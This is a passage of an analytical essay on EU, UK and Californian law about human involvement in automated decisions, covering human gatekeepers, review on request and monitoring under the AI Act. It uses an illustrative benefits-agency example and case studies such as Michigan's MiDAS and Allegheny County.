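In both SCHUFA and Uber, the process began with a machine and ended with a person. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale had warned in 2021, in *Is that your final decision?*, that many real systems don't follow such a simple sequence. They identified five complications in applying Article 22 to processes with several stages, and all five could arise at the benefits agency.

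A process can involve plenty of human work on average and still be automatic for some people. Suppose the agency's system automatically suspends the clearest cases and sends only the doubtful ones to caseworkers. The agency could truthfully report that its caseworkers study thousands of files a year, even though no human reviews the clear cases. Since the right in Article 22 belongs to each person, the sensible test is how that person's own claim was handled. An organisation has little reason to describe its process claim by claim.

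It can be unclear which step in a process counts as the decision. The SCHUFA judgment later partly answered this for scores that others follow, but a long process might contain several outputs that each narrow the next person's choices.

It can also be unclear whether merely possible effects count. The agency's system compares every claim with tax records each night, and most claimants are unaffected. If the law counts only effects that materialise, the nightly check is not a significant decision for those claimants, and people have no protection until the harm has occurred. If it also counts possible effects, the agency makes an automated decision about every claimant every night, and Article 22 would cover an enormous amount of routine checking.

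An early automated stage can rule out outcomes that a human might have chosen later. If software cuts a thousand job applicants to twenty, a recruiter may interview the twenty carefully and use her full authority in choosing among them, but the software has already rejected the other 980. This is true even if the company regards the recruiter as the person who decides on hiring.

Finally, attention to the last step distracts from earlier steps, where the more important choices may lie. Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could produce clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic systems. The SCHUFA judgment partly supports their doubt, because it settled an important question by introducing a standard, "draws strongly", that later courts will have to interpret.

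### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new version would list the situations in which organisations may make solely automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a departure from the general ban.

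The list of exceptions would stay much the same, covering contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The larger change is to the contract exception. Under the existing guidelines, automation is not "necessary" for a contract if the organisation has another effective and less intrusive way of doing the job, which may well be a person. The Commission wanted the exception to apply whether or not a human could have taken the decision.

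National governments, negotiating in the Council, have partly reversed the proposed change to Article 22. Their first draft appeared to drop the change altogether, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed the move. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, again worded the article as a right. But its explanatory recital kept the Commission's point that an organisation may automate a contractual decision even if a human could make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive, but it need not compare them with a human.

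None of this is law yet, and the existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can start only when Parliament has agreed its own position, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In March, EU leaders called for agreement on all such packages by the end of the year.

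Both the Commission's version and the May draft keep the word "solely". They would change when an organisation may leave a decision to a machine, but not how much a human must do before the decision counts as hers. They could still indirectly reduce the use of nominal human reviewers, because a lender that may openly automate its loan decisions has less reason to pay someone to click through them. The benefits agency would gain nothing from the change, because it relies on legal authorisation instead of contracts.

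### The British and Californian tests

Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act puts into statute a standard that the EU leaves to guidelines and courts. It doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers make regulations on what counts.

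The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives more detail in its guidance on AI. It wrote the guidance under the old law and closely followed the European approach. Under this guidance, reviewers should actively check a recommendation instead of applying it routinely, have the authority and competence to go against it, and weigh it against all the available data and any additional factors. The Act's test fits this guidance well. The Act mostly changes what happens when a decision fails the test. Organisations may now make most solely automated decisions as long as they inform people, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

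California's privacy regulator instead defined what the human must do. Its regulations on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, have until January 2027 to comply.

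| | When protections apply | What the human must do to prevent this | What happens if she falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The decision is based "solely" on automated processing | Exercise actual influence, with authority and competence, according to the guidelines | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK | The decision has "no meaningful human involvement" | Not defined in the Act; the ICO's guidance resembles the EU's | The decision is usually lawful, with safeguards |
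| California | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result | The business owes people notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a way to opt out |

In September 2026 California also adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone, after the governor vetoed a bill with a similar aim the year before. How well the law protects workers will depend on how much a manager must do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone. If confirming the decision were enough, Uber's procedure in Kraków would have met the law's requirement.

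### Four hundred files a day

Suppose the agency's caseworker has to clear 400 flagged files a day. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 72 seconds for each. She is experienced, she has the power to refuse any suspension, and she has approved nearly all of them. Her screen shows the flag and a short summary, and she can open the full file.

None of the three laws sets a minimum time per file, and 72 seconds is sometimes enough. If the tax office reports a salary and the claimant has declared none, an experienced caseworker may see the problem at once. But she would need longer to find out that the "salary" was a late payment for work done before the claim began, and she can't phone 400 claimants a day.

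Under EU law, the suspension is clearly a decision with legal effects, so the dispute would be about whether it was "solely" automated. The agency would stress the caseworker's experience and her power to refuse. Under the guidelines, she should also consider the relevant data and actually influence the result, and here the agency's own workload target counts against it. After the Uber ruling, the agency would be wise to bring records of the files she opened and the claims she cleared. Under SCHUFA, if a flag leads to a suspension in almost all cases, a court might treat the flag itself as the decision, however competent the caseworker is. The agency would probably lose on one of these grounds, and its suspensions would then be unlawful unless a law authorised automated suspensions.

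A British agency would probably get the same answer on human involvement, because the system predicts fraud from personal data, which is profiling, and the caseworker adds little to its prediction. But the agency could keep suspending payments this way if it provided the required safeguards. If the files contain health data, as disability claims do, the tighter limits could apply and bring the result closer to the EU's.

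California's privacy regulations apply to businesses, so suppose the caseworker works for a lender instead and approves 400 loan refusals a day that a system has proposed. She understands the scores and has authority to reverse them, which satisfies two parts of the definition. But if she reads only the score and the summary, she doesn't meet the remaining part, which requires her to analyse other relevant information too. The lender would then have to give applicants notice of the technology and, unless an exception applied, let them opt out.

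California's test is the easiest to apply because it depends on what the person did, but it is also easier to satisfy without changing any results. If the lender gave the analyst ten minutes per application and she studied the payslips but still followed the score in almost every case, she would probably pass in California. She might not in the EU, because the test in SCHUFA is how strongly the result depends on the score. It seems harsh to call a decision automated when a careful analyst has done her job and agrees with a good score. But her care does little for an applicant whose score is wrong if she trusts it anyway.

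The caseworker might also manage the workload herself by spending ten minutes on each of the twenty most doubtful files, which would leave 280 minutes for the other 380, or about 44 seconds each. She would probably catch more errors this way, and a regulator looking at her twenty careful decisions could well find meaningful human involvement. As in the first complication that Binns and Veale described, a human would be involved in some claimants' decisions but, in effect, not in the others, although all 400 claimants would get the same letter.

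## The human as gatekeeper at the end of the loop

Humans act as gatekeepers at the end of the loop because many outputs cannot take effect until someone approves them. Where researchers or agencies have counted, reviewers stopped some wrong outputs but let many others through, and they could do nothing about errors that never reached them. How many errors reviewers catch seems to depend less on their duty to sign than on whether they have knowledge that the system lacks.

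The phrase "end-of-the-loop gatekeepers" comes from Crootof and colleagues' discussion of a sign-off rule in the draft AI Act. It fits the caseworker in the benefits agency.

### From the flag to the click

Only claims that score above the system's threshold reach the caseworker. If that threshold is low, she gets many false alarms, which can wear her down. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where AI scanners pick out spectators who may be carrying weapons for staff to search. In April 2025 two men allegedly got firearms past both the scanners and the staff. Early reports suggested human error, but Chiodo and colleagues point out that the staff had to search a great many people before the match, nearly all of them unarmed, and may have stopped trusting the scanners.

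The caseworker then sees only what the screen shows her, which may be very little. The fire detection system at Notre-Dame, another of Chiodo and colleagues' examples, was not AI, but it had a human gatekeeper because fire alarms in France never call the fire brigade automatically. When the cathedral caught fire in April 2019, the system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty, on his third day in the job, asked a guard to check, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than half an hour after the first detection. The rule was meant to prevent false callouts, but such a rule also delays the response to real fires.

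At a minimum, the caseworker can approve or refuse. A better gate would also let her ask the claimant for a payslip, suspend part of the payment or pass the file to a specialist. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a written explanation, a tired caseworker will probably approve more often, whatever she thinks of the file.

Finally, the agency records what she did. If it stores only her name, the time and the result, it can later prove that someone clicked, but it can't tell whether she was right. To find out, it would also have to record what she opened and why she made her decision, and investigate a sample of cases, including ones she approved.

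### Ten thousand claims

To illustrate what such a gate can achieve, suppose the agency's system checks 10,000 claims and flags 1,000 of them, 400 wrongly. The caseworker overturns 30% of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones.

| Illustrative figures | Wrong flags | Right flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the caseworker | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| She overturns | 120 | 30 | 150 |
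| She approves | 280 | 570 | 850 |

The reviewer corrects 120 wrong flags but mistakenly clears 30 true cases of fraud. She approves the other 280 wrong flags, so a third of the suspensions she approves affect people who did nothing wrong, compared with 40% without her review. The 280 families affected might still reasonably question the value of that review.

The caseworker never sees the 9,000 claims without a flag. If 2% of them were fraudulent, she would miss all 180 cases, however careful she was. A human gatekeeper can only reduce the number of people flagged. An agency that wants to catch what its system overlooks needs someone in a separate role to examine a sample of unflagged claims.

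The caseworker's value also depends on how accurate the flags are. When 400 of 1,000 flags are wrong, she corrects four errors for every true case she loses. Suppose the agency improves the system until only 50 are wrong, and she still overturns the same proportions of right and wrong flags. She now corrects 15 errors and loses about 48 true cases. Below roughly 143 wrong flags in 1,000, she overturns more right flags than wrong ones, which is a small example of Huq's worry about "undue process". She may still be worth keeping, because losing the rent money for a month is worse for a claimant than one undetected fraud is for the agency. If the agency thinks a wrongful suspension is more than about three times as bad as a missed fraud, it should keep her even when only 50 flags are wrong.

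The agency could not tell from its usual records which situation it was in, because they would show only that she overturned 15% of flags. A colleague who overturned 15% at random would have the same record, though he would correct 60 wrong flags and overturn 90 right ones.

### Michigan, with and without a human

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, is a rare case in which people later counted the errors made with and without human involvement. The state built it when money was short. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Bridge Michigan describes the system as designed to operate without human oversight, and from October 2013 to August 2015 it decided fraud cases, some dating back to 2007, with no human backup. Government Technology reported that the agency later acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000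 people in that period.

The published error rates come from more than one count. The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Crootof and colleagues and News From The States both attribute the 93% to an audit, and the latter says Michigan's Auditor General reviewed 22,000 cases. But the Associated Press (2017) reported the 93% separately from an audit of the agency, as the result of a review made public the month before. In either case, 93% of 22,000 is about 20,500, which fits the number of false accusations that the agency acknowledged. Testimony to the Maryland General Assembly gives an error rate of 85% for the 40,195 cases that the algorithm decided alone, and Huq uses the same figure. The 93% and 85% figures probably describe a smaller and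 a larger set of cases from the same system.

For cases with some human involvement, the error rate was 44%. These cases were probably different from the start, and human review probably contributed less than the gap between 85% and 44% suggests. Suppose reviewers had received 1,000 cases with the same 85% error rate, so that 850 were wrong and 150 right. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%, they would have had to reject about 730 of the wrong cases, or 86%, without losing a single right one. That would make them far better than any other reviewers in this section.

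Michigan is now trying a different arrangement for food assistance. Michigan Advance reported in *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that the state's health department has given staff an AI tool that helps them review cases line by line before benefits are paid. The state has a financial reason to want accuracy, because a new federal law makes states pay part of the benefits according to their payment error rate. Under MiDAS, by contrast, the state collected penalties whether or not the accusations were true.

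### What the reviewer knows that the system doesn't

An experiment can separate reviewers' skill from the difficulty of their cases, which Michigan's figures cannot do. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 participants, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how well American high school students had done in a maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles with details such as the student's favourite subject and family background. Participants could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers had selected the estimates so that the two were almost identical. In one group the chosen estimate automatically became the participant's answer, while in the other group participants could change it first.

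Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate, and being able to adjust the estimate raised this by 7 percentage points. Those who could adjust it also felt more confident in their answers, but their answers were slightly less accurate. They were off from the student's true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the unadjusted estimates.

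Participants changed the estimate 63% of the time, even though it was already filled in on the screen, so they were not simply rubber-stamping it. But they intervened slightly less often on the least accurate quarter of estimates, which missed by at least 26 percentiles, than on the rest (60% compared with 64%). When they did intervene, they also made smaller changes to these estimates. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed to serve as an "emergency brake".

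A difference of 0.6 percentiles is small, and the participants were students in Switzerland guessing about American teenagers, with no feedback on their accuracy. They could also enter any number, which a strict gatekeeper can't. The finding about large errors is more interesting and may have a simple explanation. Participants saw the same profile that the model had used. A large error means that a teenager did much better or worse than the profile suggested, so participants had no sign that the model was wrong. If that is right, we should expect the same problem whenever a gatekeeper has only the system's own information. She can second-guess the system, but she has no way to know when she should.

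Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wanted to drop it needed a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed some wrong data into the tool, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the glitch to test whether workers had noticed the wrong scores.

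Call workers often noticed when a displayed score was wrong. They sent 66% of all reports with the "mandatory" label for investigation, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and only around 30% of the others. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the underscored reports they investigated, and for 15% of the other reports they investigated. The call workers had therefore identified families who needed help but whose displayed scores understated their risk.

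De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why the workers did so well. The workers had the details of the call and the time to look up the family's records in the county's own system, where the data was correct even when the tool had garbled it. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. It is not known whether new staff who have always worked with a score would do as well.

In the study, a "wrong" score was mostly one that differed from the score the tool should have calculated, so this result does not show that human judgement is generally better than the tool.

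The study shows that people can catch a tool's malfunctions, but it provides less evidence about whether they can catch errors the tool makes when working as designed. Even when the tool malfunctioned, most reports wrongly labelled "mandatory" led to an investigation.

The supervisor in Allegheny County also had an odd role for a gatekeeper. She had to approve only the cases in which a worker disagreed with the tool, so her approval was a check on the worker rather than on the tool. That may be sensible where dropping a report could leave a child in danger. Under the same rule in the benefits agency, a caseworker could suspend a payment without approval but would need approval to let it continue.

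### Gates that demand more than a signature

A few laws specify what a gatekeeper must do before an output can take effect. Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, or identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

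The draft that Crootof and colleagues discussed in 2023 required two people to confirm the match, but it didn't require them to do so separately, and it mentioned their competence only in the preamble. Requiring separate confirmation would be more valuable than adding a competence requirement. Suppose two reviewers each had the benefits caseworker's error rates, judged every flag independently, and could each block it. Together they would stop 204 of the 400 wrong flags, compared with 120 for one reviewer, but they would also block about 58 of the 600 right ones, compared with 30. If they sat at the same screen and the second usually agreed with the first, the second review would add little, though the agency would still pay for it.

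Independence is hard to secure, because two officers who see the same blurred image next to the same high-confidence match may make the same mistake without conferring. The Act at least requires the system's logs to identify who verified each match, so an investigator can find and question them. But EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and these are the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

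The Court of Justice examined the reviewer's work more closely in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) in June 2022. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the law under which airlines hand passenger data to the authorities, who automatically compare it with databases and preset criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The underlying EU directive already required a person to review every match individually. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 these reviews had found that at least five out of six matched people had been falsely matched.

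These reviewers reject far more matches than most human gatekeepers do. Without their review, the authorities would have had to pursue five innocent travellers for every real lead. But the figure counts the matches that reviewers rejected, so it can't show how many false matches they let through.

The Court upheld the directive only on a strict reading, part of which concerns the review. Member states must give reviewers clear rules. The units that process the data must set objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates. They must document the reviews so that others can check them. If the reviewer and the machine disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

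The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human involvement, partly because it might be impossible to understand why such a system had produced a match, and individual review would then risk becoming pointless. The Court started from what a reviewer needs to be able to check and excluded systems that would prevent it, whereas an agency usually buys a system first and then looks for someone to supervise it.

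American law on medical software shows how little the law can require of a human gatekeeper. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that makes recommendations to doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, its maker intends doctors to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. Crootof and colleagues point out that the developer's intention is enough; the law does not require doctors to review anything. The team behind Duke University's Sepsis Watch, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, worked with regulatory officials to make sure that the software met these conditions.

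### Whether the end is the right place to look

Some scholars think that picturing a human at the end of a loop misleads lawmakers. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, argues that because humans are always in the loop somewhere, a law that merely inserts or removes a person at one point tends to backfire. In five case studies, she found that such laws left the values they were meant to protect more vulnerable or their goals harder to achieve.

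Jones opens with a case in which the human gatekeeper failed. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down a passenger jet with 290 civilians on board. By Jones's account, an automated radar system designed to detect Soviet bombers had initially identified the plane as an enemy, and nobody on the crew was willing to challenge it. A person had to launch the missile, so the system would have met any statutory requirement for a human at the end of the loop. The failure came from what the designers had built the system to detect and how the crew had come to treat its output.

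She contrasts this with a 2005 online chess tournament in which two amateurs working with computers beat both a supercomputer and teams of grandmasters. The amateurs were weaker players than the grandmasters but better at using their computers. This is an awkward lesson for legislators, because it is much easier to require that a person be involved than to require that the person and the machine work together well.

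*Approaching the human in the loop* (2022), by the Swedish legal scholars Enarsson, Enqvist and Naarttijärvi, makes a narrower objection. They compare policing, social welfare and the moderation of online content, and argue that the human's role depends on the law surrounding each, including data protection, constitutional principles and administrative law. A legislator therefore can't work out from a general theory of the human in the loop what a particular reviewer should do. They also want researchers to study how these arrangements work in practice, which legal texts alone can't show. Approval does have different consequences in the three fields. A police officer who accepts a match may stop someone in the street within minutes, while a caseworker's approval leads to a letter and a right of appeal, and a moderator's approval removes a post that the platform can restore.

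Chiodo and colleagues model the machine mathematically, as a program that can pause and send a question to a human. They treat the human as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for an outside source of answers. A question is "real" only if the human's answer can change the program's final output, and stopping the program doesn't count as a change. Their three arrangements differ in the number of real questions. Trivial monitoring has none. An endpoint action has exactly one, and the answer becomes the output. An involved interaction has more than one, with no limit fixed in advance.

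Chiodo and colleagues class a gatekeeper who can only approve or refuse as a trivial monitor, and regard such arrangements as especially vulnerable to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to say no. They want the law to require at least an endpoint action in high-stakes settings, and ideally an involved interaction. In credit scoring, the system might prompt the analyst to decide whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, or what to use in place of a missing credit history, before it calculates anything.

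Baum and Laux's causal test puts the gatekeeper in the loop, while Chiodo and colleagues' computational classification groups trivial monitoring with being "on the loop". The computational classification better suits an engineer who wants to improve outputs, and the causal test better suits a lawyer who wants to know whether a decision can take effect without human approval.

Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that more human involvement also has a drawback, because when a human and a machine have influenced each other at many points, it becomes very hard to work out which of them caused an error. A gatekeeper's decision at least leaves a clear record of who approved what, although that clarity makes it easy to blame the last human in the chain.

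It is also risky to give the person at the end more influence without deciding what she should use it for. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider an employment service whose leaders choose an algorithm to recommend training for job seekers, while local staff make the final decision. The leaders may want to improve the chances of a particular group, and staff who don't know this may offer training to whoever seems most likely to find work. They prove that leaders who ignore staff overrides when choosing an algorithm will in some cases pick the wrong one, even if staff may override only a small fraction of recommendations. One remedy they offer is to choose the algorithm that gives the best result under the worst pattern of overrides that the rules allow.

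The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. A version of it could easily occur at the benefits agency. If most of the caseworker's 150 refusals went to claimants who wrote fluent letters, the suspensions would fall more heavily on people who struggle with forms, even if each refusal looked reasonable on its own.

Human review at the end of the loop is still useful because it is often the only point at which anyone considers the particular person before the outcome affects her. But Jones is right that it is a poor place to repair a badly designed system. The Court of Justice seems to have taken the better approach in the passenger data case, where it regulated the system, the criteria and the reviewer together.

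### Review on request

The law can let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision, instead of requiring a human to approve every decision first. When the GDPR permits an automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person affected at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the automated decision, as it would at the benefits agency, that law must provide its own suitable safeguards.

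The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for online platforms. Users have at least six months to complain after a platform removes their post or suspends their account. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This wording would allow software to draft the answer while a person supervises. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so complaints can reveal errors of omission that the benefits caseworker would never see.

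A reviewer on request has an advantage over a gatekeeper because the claimant can tell her something new. For example, the agency's data may not include the payslip that explains the "undeclared income". The two studies of reviewers suggest that reviewers detect errors through information from outside the system.

The disadvantage is that she hears only from people who object. Suppose the agency abolishes its gate and suspends all 1,000 flagged claims automatically, including the 400 wrong ones. One in four of the wrongly suspended claimants objects, and because they send documents, the reviewer corrects 60% of their cases. That is twice the gatekeeper's rate, but she corrects only 60 errors, compared with the gatekeeper's 120, and 340 people stay wrongly suspended. To match the gatekeeper's total, she would need half of the 400 wrongly suspended claimants to object. Crootof and colleagues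 suggest that if the review takes place before the suspension takes effect, it arguably puts a human in the loop.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulating the systems as a whole. They also show that such a right can take very different forms. The law may set precise rules for the procedure or only a general standard, and it may or may not define the grounds on which the person is entitled to win. Article 22(3) specifies little of this, since it doesn't say what the reviewer must examine or when she must change the result.

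Huq's point that wealthier people are better placed to appeal applies to these rights too, and generous rights may widen the gap if only some people know how to use them. MiDAS relied on people to speak up, but many never saw its questionnaires. Michigan's Auditor General later found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The large-scale corrections began when the state reviewed the cases itself, whether or not anyone had objected. The class action was settled for $20 million in the autumn of 2022, after a wait of nearly nine years for the people affected, by the Ford School's count.

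## The human as monitor of a running system

Unlike a reviewer on request, who waits until someone complains, a monitor has to find problems unprompted while the system keeps making decisions.

Suppose the tax office changes its file format, and the benefits agency's system starts to read yearly incomes as monthly ones. Thousands of claimants now appear to earn far too much to qualify for benefits. If a caseworker had to approve each suspension, payments would continue until the caseworker acted. If the system suspends payments by itself, the supervisor can prevent the harm only by noticing that something is wrong, understanding that the cause is bad data rather than fraud, and intervening before payday. If he has an 80% chance of managing each step once he has managed the one before, he will succeed only about half the time.

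On the other hand, he might notice a fault that the caseworker would miss. She handles one file at a time, and many of the wrong incomes would look plausible on their own, but he sees 3,000 flags on a day that normally brings 1,000. Monitoring works best for faults that change the totals. His dashboard would not show that the system had misclassified a single claimant's tax refund as salary.

### What the provider must build

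The first four paragraphs of Article 14 of the AI Act, available in their current form in the European Commission's *Article 14*, set the main EU rules for this role. They apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in policing, hiring and access to essential services. The agency's system would almost certainly qualify, even with caseworkers checking its flags. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. Under the GDPR, by contrast, enough human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22.

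The provider has to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether the deployer uses the system as intended or misuses it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. A company that sells fraud software should therefore expect that a busy agency may treat flags as findings of fraud, and should design the software with that in mind. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly check of sample files, or do both.

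The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
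- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

To understand the system's limits, the agency's supervisor would need to know, for instance, that it has no access to payslips and does badly with irregular incomes, but the provider may be unable to tell him. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a model hiring system that uses another company's general-purpose AI to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The company that builds the hiring system is responsible for complying with the Act, but it may not get the technical information it needs from the developer of the underlying model. The recruiter who uses the system then struggles to oversee it.

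The stop button is probably the easiest item to build, but someone still has to work out what counts as a safe state. Claimants still get paid when the agency stops a system that only suspends payments, whereas if the same software also issues the payments, stopping it the day before payday may leave all of them without rent money.

These duties all concern what the overseer is able to do, but whether he does it depends largely on the deployer, which has a separate duty to assign competent people. Regulators also need a way to test whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers checklists, with items such as whether a stop button exists. These would be simple to apply, but an agency could tick every item without reducing any risk. No checklist could be complete, because each requirement can always be made more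 specific.

### A duty to be aware

The item on automation bias may be the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier one. They find little in the drafting history to explain why the Act names this bias and not others, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

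Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the Act requires only awareness of automation bias. A provider could read this as a duty to display a warning, such as a line on the supervisor's screen saying that people trust computers too much. They argue that the provider should have to take measures that reduce the bias, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) supports them, citing studies in which explicit briefings about the risk did not weaken people's automation bias.

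The Act also places the duty on the provider, although the provider controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how much work the supervisor has, how tired he gets and whether he must answer for the results. If the agency gives him four other systems to watch, better screen design is unlikely to make up for it. Laux and Ruschemeier would read a matching duty into the deployer's obligation to assign competent people. This is plausible, but an agency could object that the obligation doesn't mention the bias.

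Enforcement would be difficult in any case, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision seldom proves bias. The overseer might have studied the evidence and still got it wrong. Sometimes people disagree about which decisions were wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from research on hiring, a provider treats its system as fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, which is 75%, so it fails the provider's test, although picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer might still judge the result fair, and she has to follow discrimination law, not the provider's figure. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

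Because the Act addresses only excessive trust, a provider worried about fines might design its system to make overseers doubt it. But overriding correct outputs also causes errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted such errors to keep humans in control of decisions.

Automation bias also matters outside Article 14. Even in the high-risk areas, a provider may conclude that its system is exempt, for example because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority checks this conclusion beforehand, and people may still defer to the system. Complying with Article 14 also does not settle whether a decision counts as automated under data protection law. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that after the SCHUFA judgment, a decision can count as automated even if the person making it is fully aware of automation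 bias.

They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They chose the standards because they thought the EU was unlikely to amend the Act. The EU amended it a year later but did not change the wording on automation bias.

### Later dates and draft standards

The amendments postponed the high-risk duties, so providers do not yet have to comply with Article 14. These duties were to start in August 2026 for the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including access to essential services, and a year later for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. When the Commission proposed the delay, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said standards and guidelines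 should be ready before the duties apply, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

Germany's standards body, DIN, published a draft of the European standard on human oversight on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft contains requirements and guidance for every sector, but DIN says it is intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore do little about the workload and fatigue that deployers control. A companion draft on logging went out for comment in May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

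Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry interests may capture the writing of standards. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this is happening. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What a monitor can still change

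A supervisor may spot a fault too late for the people it has already affected. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish three points at which a human can make corrections.

| Timing | What the supervisor does | What he can still change for a claimant |
|---|---|---|
| During operation ("synchronous") | Watches suspensions come up and can block them | Her own case: she keeps her payment |
| Periodic ("asynchronous") | Studies last month's suspensions and has the system adjusted | Later decisions; her suspension stands unless someone reverses it separately |
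| In advance ("anticipatory") | Sets limits on what the system may do | Which decisions the system can make about her; nothing once a permitted decision goes wrong |

A supervisor acts during operation if he can still prevent the loss, however many hours have passed. If suspensions take effect after 48 hours, a supervisor who looks at them the next day is still acting during operation. If they take effect at once, the same check is periodic, and the claimant needs some other remedy.

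Baum and Laux give the example of someone who adjusts the sensitivity of a self-driving car's emergency braking in advance. They treat this as corrective involvement rather than ordinary design only if that person can later see how the car behaves and revise the setting.

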